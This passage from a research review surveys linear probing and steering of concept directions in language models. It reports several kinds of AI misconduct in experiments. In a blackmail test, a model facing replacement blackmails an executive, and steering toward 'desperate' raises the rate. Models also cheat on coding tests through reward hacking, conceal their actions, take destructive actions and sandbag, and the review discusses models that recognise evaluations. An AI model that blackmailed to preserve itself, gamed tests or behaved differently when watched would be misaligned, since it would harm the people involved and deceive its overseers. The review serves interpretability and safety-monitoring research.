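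They then steered on the words describing half the activities but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even choice into a 77% preference. Across 35 emotions, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the original correlation between emotion score and rating. These results show that the directions affect the model's choices, though steering on the description may change how the model understands the activity rather than its attitude toward it.

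The vectors also affected behaviour that developers want to prevent. In a blackmail test, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. In another test, the model is asked to write code that meets requirements no honest solution can satisfy, so it must either admit defeat or cheat. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The table gives results for one version of each test, with a steering vector 5% as long as a typical activation.

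| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, changing the strength for "desperate" from −10% to +10% raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%.

The other emotion vectors are a partial control. Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so neither general disturbance nor unpleasant emotion explains the effect. Steering toward "angry" increased blackmail only at moderate strengths. At high strengths, the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

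### Emotion or situation?

A story about a desperate person usually describes someone with few options left. The "desperate" vector might therefore represent that kind of situation rather than the emotion. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that extracting vectors from emotion stories cannot distinguish the two. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the story settings may partly confound their vectors.

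Part of Peiris's evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering that model toward pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it toward unpleasant emotions reduced them. The vector for "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as the vector for "paranoia". Peiris suggests that both put the model in a context that calls for caution. The shared effect suggests that emotion isn't the only useful description of these directions. But an explanation based on situations is very flexible, because almost any result fits some description of the situation.

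Peiris also points out that steering toward "desperate" increased cheating without making the model's text sound desperate. This is weak evidence, because people can also act out of desperation while appearing composed.

Peiris proposes testing the emotion vectors on episodes in which Mythos concealed its actions, which Anthropic had analysed with sparse autoencoder features. If the emotion scores stayed flat while concealment features were active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this behaviour. But that result wouldn't show what the "desperate" vector represents, since Sofroniew and colleagues never claim that emotion drives all misbehaviour. A more direct test would use stories in which characters face the same situation but feel differently about it.

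The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text rather than a lasting mood, and that emotion may belong to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues found separate, nearly perpendicular directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other speaker's.

The researchers also trained a logistic regression probe on dialogues to detect emotions that a character has but doesn't show. It identified these emotions in new dialogues with 76% accuracy, compared with 7% for guessing among the 15 options. On ordinary documents, however, its scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Even in the model with the best emotion directions, a probe for concealed emotion failed on text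 unlike its training data, as many deception probes did.

### Replications in open models

In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the first part of the study in Llama 3.1 8B with the same number of emotions, topics and stories. Hong set 11 criteria and reports that the model met nine, although the results table marks ten as passed. In the tests of reading, the intended emotion scored highest in 9 of the 12 scenarios, and scores moved in the expected direction in 19 of 24 tests with changing numbers.

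Steering gave a very different result. The table compares the two models, using "blissful" as the pleasant emotion for Claude and "content" for Llama.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotion: correlation with preference | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| "Hostile": correlation with preference | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Pleasant emotion: change in rating from steering | +212 | −4.6 |
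| "Hostile": change in rating from steering | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between the two kinds of effect, over 35 emotions | 0.85 | −0.96 |

Hong counts the last result as a pass because the correlation is strong, but its sign is wrong. Only 3 of the 35 emotions moved the ratings in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to pleasant emotions making Llama rate harmful activities much lower, which outweighed the gains for helpful ones. That may explain the sign, but the effects are also tiny. Llama's ratings covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but the pleasant emotion's effect was about 46 times smaller. Hong also steered at one layer, while Anthropic steered at several.

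The correlation of −0.96 doesn't mean the causal link is tighter in Llama, either. Anthropic chose its 35 emotions to cover the whole range, but Hong steered with the 35 most strongly correlated with preference, which form one pleasant group and one unpleasant group. Any consistent difference between two such groups produces a correlation near 1 or −1, however small the difference.

Emotion vectors can still change how small models write. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) steered the same Llama model and two Qwen models toward eight emotions, and reports that the emotion in their replies increased with steering strength. In Jeong's experiments, a separate classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 cases. With GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, doubling the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.95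 to 0.04. Changing the emotional tone of text seems easy, but these results don't show that the same vectors influence a model's decisions.

*Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a replication in Google's Gemma 4 31B, compressed to 4-bit precision. Pleasantness was again the main axis, explaining 32–39% of the variation among the emotion vectors at every layer tested. The project's page, *Gemotions*, reports that the vectors for near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" had cosine similarities of about 0.95 or more. The second axis separated hostile from tranquil emotions rather than matching intensity.

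The blackmail test was much less convincing. The model blackmailed the executive in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. *Gemotions* presents this as evidence of causal influence because every change is in the expected direction. But with 100 trials per condition, none of the three steered rates differs from the unsteered rate by much more than one standard error. Even the largest gap, between 82% and 91%, falls just short of statistical significance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase.

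*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined a model without chat training but did not steer it. The paper also cites conflicting findings on how much emotion vectors depend on the stories used to extract them. The geometry has replicated fairly well in open models, but the evidence that emotion vectors influence blackmail and cheating comes almost entirely from studies of Claude.

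### Ambition, democracy and envy

For abstract nouns, the main difficulty is separating the concept from its vocabulary. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to do this for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each, one with the concept and one without. One pair for ambition is "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". They then prompted GPT-4o again to check the labels, and kept only pairs whose labels differed.

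In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, a linear probe on the last token detected ambition with about 91% accuracy. But a probe on the average of the model's input vectors, which represent each word without its context, reached 87%. Word choice alone can therefore explain most of the result, even though the sentence structures were matched. In AxBench, a word-count classifier came similarly close to the probes.

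Shuffling the labels during training reduced accuracy to about 50%, so the probe's accuracy depends on correct labels. The probe could still rely on vocabulary, because the words also vary with the correct labels.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also applied their probes to 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences, linking the paragraphs, expressed the concept. Averaged over 50 stories, the ambition probe's score rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell afterwards. A probe on the running average of all activations up to each word did not show this pattern, which the researchers take as evidence that the model does more than combine word meanings. But the comparison puts simple word averaging at a disadvantage, because averaging over a whole story dilutes any brief signal. Averaging the input vectors within each sentence would be a better baseline.

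### Values in the abstract and in practice

Transfer from definitions to events is a harder test than new examples of the same kind. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested it for ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and patriotism, in six open models with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the probes on short discussions of each value in general terms, together with unrelated text. GPT-4o rated every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value, and each probe learned to predict these ratings from the activations:

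score = max(0, w·h + b)

They then tested the probes on descriptions of events and on the reasoning behind decisions. For example, a passage about children deciphering a diary they found in an attic expresses curiosity without using the word. In all six models, probes scored texts about their own value higher than texts about other values. This is decent evidence that the directions generalise beyond definitions, although words such as "discovered" could still help a probe detect curiosity.

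Steering along the probe directions changed whether a model judged an event relevant to a value and which of two actions it chose, but had no significant effect on judgements about the abstract discussions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be "stable anchors" that resist intervention. They also mention that steering may have had little room to change these judgements, because the models already judged most abstract passages clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant. The researchers had removed such clear cases from the tests on concrete events. Steering that raises a probability from 50% to 73% would raise one of 99% only to 99.6%, so it could have worked equally well on both kinds of text.

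A concreteness probe measures how abstract a word is, rather than detecting a particular abstract concept. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) trained such probes on Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using people's ratings of words. The probes separated the most abstract words from the most concrete ones even in early layers. Finer distinctions were easiest among words in the middle of the scale and hardest among abstract words. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. A direction that separates "justice" from "table" may therefore be poor at ranking "justice" against other abstract words.

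### Two kinds of vector for a relation

Relations such as "antonym" link two words, and a model can apply such a relation without naming it. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", it can infer the pattern and answer "dirty". Researchers can find a vector for such a relation in two ways, which give different vectors.

A function vector comes from the attention heads that most affect the answer. The researcher first breaks the pattern in the prompt, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They then replace one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measure

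effect = P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it)

After doing this for every head, they add together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that best separate prompts by relation. To score each head, the researcher computes the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. The score is the rank correlation between these similarities and an ideal table that has 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for all others, whatever the language or format.

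Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors and concept vectors for seven relations in four Llama and Qwen models. They wrote prompts as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. The methods for finding the two kinds of vector selected almost entirely different attention heads, with no overlap among the top five in any model. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions, while concept vectors grouped mainly by relation.

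To compare their effects, the researchers used prompts that mixed two tasks, such as giving an antonym and translating into French. In one example, when the model had to respond to "salty" without steering, it gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector to Llama 3.1 70B.

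| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open question | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open question | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 (starts of French antonyms) | "sweet", +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors worked best when the formats matched. When the formats differed, they also carried over the language or layout of the original prompts. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects but pushed toward the same answer whatever their source. Their effect also depended on the relation already being in the prompt. In the 2025 experiments with no examples in the prompt, function vectors worked 58% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 2% for concept vectors.

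So the vector that most affects an answer isn't necessarily the one that best represents the relation across formats. Sadeghi and Becker found a loosely similar pattern when they transferred directions from one model to another. Probes transferred more reliably than the differences of means used for steering, although Sadeghi and Becker describe this only as a tendency in the three models they tested.

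The concept-vector method may also have missed heads that specialise in one relation, because Opiełka and colleagues chose heads that represent all seven at once.

### Why "next" failed

The 2025 experiments produced no stable vector for "previous" or "next", but the comparison with "antonym" was uneven. The word relations (translation, antonym and category) differ from one another in many ways, while "previous" and "next" use the same material and differ only in direction, so a head has less to distinguish them by.

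The formats also required different skills. In one, the model had to recall what follows an item in a familiar list, such as the days of the week. In the others, it had to find the word or letter next to a star in a row of symbols. The larger model was almost perfect on familiar lists but only 62% accurate on the rows of symbols.

Opiełka and colleagues then tested whether the model could apply "next" to an unfamiliar order. They gave it letter puzzles such as "abc becomes abd, so what does ghi become?" The puzzles used either the normal alphabet or a rearranged one shown in the prompt. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% after two changes to the order, and zero after ten. The activations for different versions of "next" formed separate groups. This suggests that the model used separate methods for familiar lists and new sequences. If so, it may have had no general concept of "next"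 for a direction to represent.

### What the successes have in common

Whether a model has a direction for a concept probably depends partly on how much text expresses that concept. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict human writing benefits from representing emotions, since an angry customer and a satisfied one write differently. When they applied their emotion vectors to Claude before chat training, the scores largely matched the finished model's, with correlations of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. This suggests that the emotion directions came mostly from the original training text. Opiełka and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who found that linear methods decode relations more successfully when the concepts are common in training data.

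But frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the model had no stable vector for "next" even though training text is full of counting and days of the week. To have a stable vector, a concept may also need to have similar effects wherever it appears. Desperation changes how a character speaks and acts in stories on many topics, and finding an antonym is much the same task in English and French. Finding the day after Monday has less in common with finding a word beside a star.

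Probes also work better when the concept is visible in the example texts. Writers can convey fear or curiosity through events and actions, so a researcher can check whether a text expresses it. Hidden emotion lacks such evidence, and the probe for it learned something else. Visibility would also explain why steering with personality traits worked well in earlier experiments, even though the traits are abstract. But none of these studies varied frequency, consistency or visibility while holding the concept fixed, so the relative importance of these three factors is unknown.

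## Do larger models give more reliable directions?

Trained probes usually become more accurate as models grow, and on several safety tasks the improvement is regular enough to predict from smaller models. Difference-of-means directions taken from one dataset and tested on another have not improved consistently with model size. Steering often works less well in larger models, though there is less evidence for this.

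### Truth in three LLaMA-2 models

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark claimed that larger models represent truth more abstractly. Their clearest evidence came from two sets of statements about numbers, "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". They plotted the activations of three LLaMA-2 models along the two directions in which the data varied most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones in both sets, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, true statements separated from false ones along the same direction in both sets.

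The opposite directions suggest that the most prominent feature in the 13B model was something other than truth. It might have been whether the first number is bigger. When it is, a "larger than" statement is true and a "smaller than" statement is false.

The 13B model may still have had a truth direction. A plot of this kind shows whichever feature varies most, so it can miss a less prominent truth direction. Probes trained on both sets of number statements transferred to Spanish words in the 13B model as well as in the 70B one, which suggests that the smaller model did have such a direction. Greater size may therefore have made an existing representation of truth more prominent.

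A similar change occurs across the layers of a single model. In the 13B model, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles in slightly later layers, and along a shared direction after that. Poulis and colleagues later measured much the same change in an 8B model.

Marks and Tegmark also found that probes generalised better in the two larger models than in the 7B one. But the comparison covered only three models from one family, and the plots don't show how fast directions improve with size.

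### Two laws for trained probes

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured the trend across 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on 32 to a million labelled examples. Public safety datasets were unsuitable because probes either scored well on them from the start or used up the labels before their scores levelled off. On 14 of these datasets, a classifier that saw only words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00.

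Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs. One truth pair consists of "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The truth statements cover 37 relations, such as birthplace and political party. The test set uses different relations from the training set, so a good score requires some transfer between relations, though only among short factual statements.

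They tested a logistic regression on the last token at a single layer and a probe called CC++, which uses every layer at every token and scores a text by its highest smoothed token score. Neither is a difference of means. The figures below are for CC++ unless stated otherwise.

Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. With enough labels, the error levels off at a floor that depends on the number of parameters N, in billions:

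E(N) = A·N^(−α)

For truth in the Qwen 2.5 models, A is about 0.15 and α about 0.22. The floor is therefore about 0.098 at 7B (0.15 × 7^(−0.22)) and about 0.059 at 72B, which correspond to AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.94. Each doubling of model size lowers the floor by about 14%, so halving it takes a model about 23 times as large.

The second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

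The fraction at the end is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that remains. For truth in Qwen 2.5, the constant B is about 3,400. A probe closes half the gap when D = B/√N, which is about 1,300 labels at 7B and 400 at 72B. Because of the square root, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap to its own floor.

The two laws together give these errors for truth:

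| Labels | 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The size law fits closely, with no Qwen 2.5 model more than 0.012 from the line. The label law fits less closely, with a typical deviation of 0.030 and a maximum of 0.115, so the upper rows of the table are approximate.

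The size law is better tested on models left out of the fit. Wu and Wei fitted it to Qwen 2.5 models of up to 3B and used it to predict probe errors on the 32B and 72B models, across several tasks and both kinds of probe. With the most labels, 68% of the predictions came within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 23% when the error was assumed to stay the same as on the 3B model. With last-token probes, the trend had a similar slope in the chat versions of Qwen 2.5, and errors were lower than on the base versions at every size.

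Not everything a probe can read follows such a law. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed Pythia models for information given earlier in the prompt. Accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters but ended between 0.65 and 0.71 in every model with at least a billion, which looks more like a threshold followed by a plateau.

Some of the improvement on truth may come from larger models storing more facts, rather than from a cleaner representation of truth. Many of the statements are about obscure people and places, and a probe can't recover a truth value that the model can't compute. Training for longer also helps. In OLMo-3 7B, the last-token error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model.

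Wu and Wei's sycophancy dataset partly addresses this, because it keeps only facts that the smallest Qwen 2.5 chat model judged correctly. Error still fell as model size increased, and it fell faster than it did for truth. But only about one pair in eight passed this filter, whereas one in four would pass if a model answered "yes" or "no" at random. Many of the remaining facts could be lucky guesses, so we can't be sure that the smallest model knew them.

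### Do more abstract concepts gain more from size?

The six tasks differ a good deal in how much they gain. The table gives the size law for each one in Qwen 2.5.

| Task | What the probe must tell apart | Error at 1B | Change in error per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.054 | −25% |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with false and with true claims | 0.115 | −25% |
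| Truth | False and true statements | 0.147 | −14% |
| Jailbreak | The same kinds of request inside text meant to defeat refusal, or in code | 0.172 | −13% |
| Prompt injection | The same kinds of request hidden in data such as e-mails | 0.093 | −12% |
| Policy violation | Content that breaks a given rule and content that does not | 0.129 | −11% |

This order doesn't match any obvious ranking by abstractness. The harm, jailbreak and prompt injection tasks all involve judging whether a request is harmful, and they use largely the same pairs of requests. But the gain per doubling is about twice as large for plain requests as for disguised ones, so it depends heavily on how the text presents the concept. If "abstract" means holding across different formats, jailbreak is a more abstract task than harm, and it gains less.

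Policy violation has the flattest slope of the six judgements. It is arguably also the most abstract, because it requires applying a written rule to a case. However, Wu and Wei suspect that its labels, which mix human votes, listed categories and the judgements of other models, contain more errors, and wrong labels flatten the slope. If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, even a perfect detector has a measured error of 0.05, and a drop in true error from 0.10 to 0.05 appears as a drop from 0.14 to only 0.095.

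None of the tasks involves a state that the text conceals. In the sycophancy dataset, the assistant gives the same reply in both examples of a pair, and the label records whether the user's claim is false. This label is close to the one Pandey used, and it doesn't show whether the model abandoned an answer it believed. The laws therefore provide little evidence about whether size helps with hidden concepts such as deception.

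The benefit of size depends about as much on the model family as on the task. For truth, each doubling of model size lowers the error by 24% in Qwen 3.5, 21% in Gemma 4, 14% in Qwen 2.5, 11% in OLMo-3 and 7% in Ministral-3. Some of these differences may come from the range of sizes available in each family, since the largest Ministral-3 model is less than four times the size of the smallest.

Wu and Wei found that fitting the size law to a narrow range of model sizes can give misleading results. When they fitted it to neighbouring pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and the negative value would mean that probes get slightly worse with size. The estimates became stable only when the largest model was at least ten times the size of the smallest.

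### The dispute over evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is information inside a model that distinguishes testing from deployment. It matters because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in deployment. Asking a model whether it is being tested may suggest to it that it is, so researchers have looked for this information in activations.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built the probe that most later work uses. They used 203 short multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated. Each question appears once with the answer that indicates a test and once with the opposite answer. They computed the difference between the mean activations for the two versions at the answer token in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

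They then scored 400 other prompts, half from evaluations and half from deployment, by averaging the projection over every token. The AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. So the direction captured more than either surface feature. But it tended to label users' ordinary maths questions as tests, presumably because they look like benchmark questions.

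Nguyen and colleagues also applied the probe to datasets for studying deception. It classified every insider-trading prompt and 94% of the sandbagging prompts as tests. That could mean that the model represents these scenarios as artificial, or that the prompts share the format of the benchmark prompts. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used the same probe to choose among rewrites meant to make test prompts sound more like real use. If the probe partly measures format instead of awareness, that error would carry over to the rewritten tests.

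*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied the recipe to 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size. The evidence is a smoothed trend line through the scores of each model's best probe, where the score is the distance of the probe's AUROC from 0.5 in either direction. A probe that ranks the prompts backwards can therefore count as strong evidence of awareness.

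They also left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing earlier reports that those models had seen benchmark data in training. Their appendix shows that Qwen did not follow the upward trend. Removing a family that breaks the pattern makes the remaining fit less convincing, even if the exclusion was reasonable. The chat template also affected the results. With the same GPT-OSS-20B model, the developer's own template gave a much higher peak than two alternatives.

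In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same 203 pairs and test set but tested more model sizes within each family. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation or deployment. The table gives the results for two families.

| Model | Highest AUROC | Best layer, as share of depth | Accuracy when asked |
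|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |

As model size increases, the AUROC changes irregularly in Qwen 2.5 and falls steadily in Gemma 2. The highest score in the study, 0.873, came from a Llama model with only a billion parameters. With 400 prompts, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.026, so the gap between the two largest Qwen models could be noise. The fall in Gemma is too large to be explained by noise.

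Manek also checked whether the models had memorised the test. They did not complete the test questions when given the first 60% of each, and the questions were less predictable to them than similar ones from the same benchmark. This weakens the reason for excluding Qwen, although Manek notes that the models could have learned about AI evaluation more broadly.

Some of the irregularity may come from the Qwen models themselves. Manek's AUROC drops at 7B and again at 32B, the same two sizes where Wu and Wei found higher errors than their size law predicts. Wu and Wei's deviations were very small, though, so the overlap may be a coincidence.

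Manek suggests that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available from the earliest layers. But if Manek's layer numbering is right, the 0.754 reflects the words in the prompt, not recognition of a test from context. By that numbering, the best layer in the 14B Qwen model is the very first. The activations come from the input to that layer, so they are input embeddings, which depend only on the token itself. A direction computed from them can reflect only which letters or words the answers used, and averaging its scores over a prompt amounts to a weighted word count.

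*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) gives a broader reason to doubt these scores. It paired several ways of announcing an evaluation with several ways of suggesting deployment, and used the same task text with each pair. The ranking of the models changed with the wording. Suppose one wording gives model X an AUROC of 0.80 and model Y 0.70, while another gives them 0.65 and 0.75. More test prompts would make each number more precise but wouldn't show which model is more aware. Averaging over many wordings would help, but neither Chaudhary and colleagues nor Manek did this.

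The same re-analysis found that a test prompt's surface form largely predicts whether it counts as an evaluation. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation recovered much of each published score. This seriously weakens the evidence on both sides, because such a score may rise or fall without any change in awareness.

Two other experiments try to separate awareness from format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) crosses the purpose of a prompt (evaluation or deployment) with its format (benchmark or casual), so that a probe can't succeed on all four combinations by detecting format alone. However, the casual evaluation prompts are opening turns from a dialogue benchmark, which may contain no sign that they come from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) extracts its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic,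 but its test compares real chats with benchmark questions, so the format problem remains there.

### How both patterns can hold

Wu and Wei did not test evaluation awareness, and the experiments that did measured something different from the probe laws.

| | Wu and Wei | Manek |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 32 to 1,000,000 labelled examples | 203 pairs |
| Method | Trained probes | Difference of means |
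| Test data | New examples in the same format | A separate dataset of ordinary prompts |
| Tokens | Same readout in training and testing, for the last-token probe | Answer token in training, average of all tokens in testing |
| Best layer in Qwen 2.5 | 64–80% of depth at every size, for truth | From 2% to 97% of depth |

Wu and Wei measured how well a classifier separates two groups when trained on labelled examples similar to the test data. Manek measured whether a direction taken from answers to one kind of question also separates prompts of another kind. A larger model could carry more information about the distinction even if Manek's direction captures it less well.

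Suppose the two groups of prompts in a small model have a d′ of 1 along the best direction, and the fixed direction has a cosine of 0.8 with it. If the noise is equal in all directions, the best probe has an AUROC of about 0.76 and the fixed direction about 0.71. In a larger model, the d′ along the best direction might rise to 2 while the cosine falls to 0.3. The best probe's AUROC would then rise to about 0.92, but the fixed direction's would fall to about 0.66.

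The change of dataset and the mismatch between tokens are more likely to explain the different trends than the small training set alone, since larger models also did better with few labels in Wu and Wei's experiments. To bring the error on truth down to 0.20, the 72B Qwen model needed about 480 labels and the 7B model needed about 6,200. Picking the highest-scoring layer on the test data adds further noise, and a deeper model has more layers to pick from.

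To test this fairly, researchers would need to train probes on many matched pairs of evaluation and deployment prompts, at several model sizes in each family, and test them on matched prompts with new wording. Until someone does this, the claims that evaluation awareness grows predictably with size and that it shrinks with size in Gemma remain unproven.

### Steering in larger models

A direction that accurately detects a concept in a large model may still fail to steer the model. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the evaluation-awareness direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was deployed recovered 83%. Because the model had been instructed to fail, whether it was being tested may have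 been irrelevant to its answers, which is close to the explanation Nguyen and colleagues offer.

Experiments comparing model sizes have produced conflicting results about whether larger models give more reliable directions. Marks and Tegmark found that steering with truth directions from logistic regression worked better in LLaMA-2 70B than in the 13B model for every training set they tried. Difference-of-means directions showed no consistent trend. Those from both sets of number statements improved from 0.26 to 0.66 at making the model treat false claims as true, where 1 is complete success, while those from statements about cities became less effective.

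Billa reports that in the Pythia models, the number of "steerable" tasks rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, the largest size tested, although growth levelled off from 2.8 billion. A task counted as steerable if the right answer could be read from an intermediate layer, so the count measures reading rather than steering. The average effect of steering also grew about 3.4 times. Very small models can't do many of these tasks at all, which limits what steering can achieve.

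Above about 7 billion parameters, more of the evidence points the other way. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) steered three sizes of Llama 2 with difference-of-means vectors and found that the largest effect on refusal shrank as the models grew. The paper attributes this to the additional computation that larger models do after the intervention, which weakens the added vector's effect. The result is suggestive, but three model sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. An effect can also shrink because the vector is smaller relative to the model's activations, which is why Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal disturbance. Arditi and colleagues could still suppress refusal by ablation in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

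*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo in 16 combinations of dataset and steering method. It scored the output by the harmonic mean of steering success, coherence and variety. The smaller model did significantly better in 8 combinations and the larger in 2, with no significant difference in the other 6. Steering success alone was also lower on average in the larger model. This is better evidence than a test of a single behaviour, but it covers only two sizes in one model family.

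A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes an informal test of whether steering can make Gemma 3 models state a false fact. The test used a vector computed from the words "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence to steer the models as they answered what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). It also measured their score on five simple coding questions at each steering strength. The smaller models had a range of strengths that produced the wrong answer without ruining the code. That range narrowed as model size increased, and the largest models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Questions about a capital city and a planet gave the same pattern in the three smaller models tested.

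Measuring the damage alongside the effect is sensible because it doesn't depend on how each model scales its activations. But steering a model toward a false fact is unusually hard. Larger models probably encode the right answer more firmly, and the author suspects that they store it redundantly across more layers, so steering at one layer can't override it. The test also used only one simple method, and commenters on the post point out that steering at more layers might work better.

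Model size may affect steering toward other kinds of target differently. The emotion vectors that changed Claude's choices had almost no such effect in an 8B Llama model, the opposite of what we would expect if steering generally became less effective as models grew. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also cites earlier findings that larger models are not necessarily more steerable and that the effect of size is not linear. Steering toward a tone or personality trait would test the effect of size more fairly than steering toward a false fact, because it would not have to override a correct answer that the larger model knows better.

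## Which checks separate a real concept direction from an artefact?

Each of the usual checks rules out one or two false explanations for a direction's success and leaves others open. Comparisons with shuffled labels for probes and with random vectors for steering are among the easiest to pass. Comparison with vectors for unrelated concepts is a harder test of steering. In a 2026 experiment, a vector about where someone put a book reportedly changed a model's blackmail rate as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did.

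### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training labels even when the activations contain nothing relevant. Scoring it on new examples exposes most of this problem, but some remains because the same words often appear in both sets. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a remedy in 2019. A control task gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. The labels have no connection to grammar or meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang then compare the two tasks:

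selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 7 points, and memorisation could explain much of the 97%. Hewitt and Liang found that the probes then popular for studying ELMo, an older language model, were not selective.

Researchers often use a simpler control, training the probe on shuffled labels and testing it on the real ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled labels, scrambled the input text, and cut their probes for abstract nouns to fewer than 80 weights. The small probes still had good accuracy, so their capacity probably doesn't explain the results. But none of these controls can detect a confound such as vocabulary.

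### What the text gives away

A text-only baseline is a simple classifier that uses the words but not the model's activations. If it does nearly as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the words.

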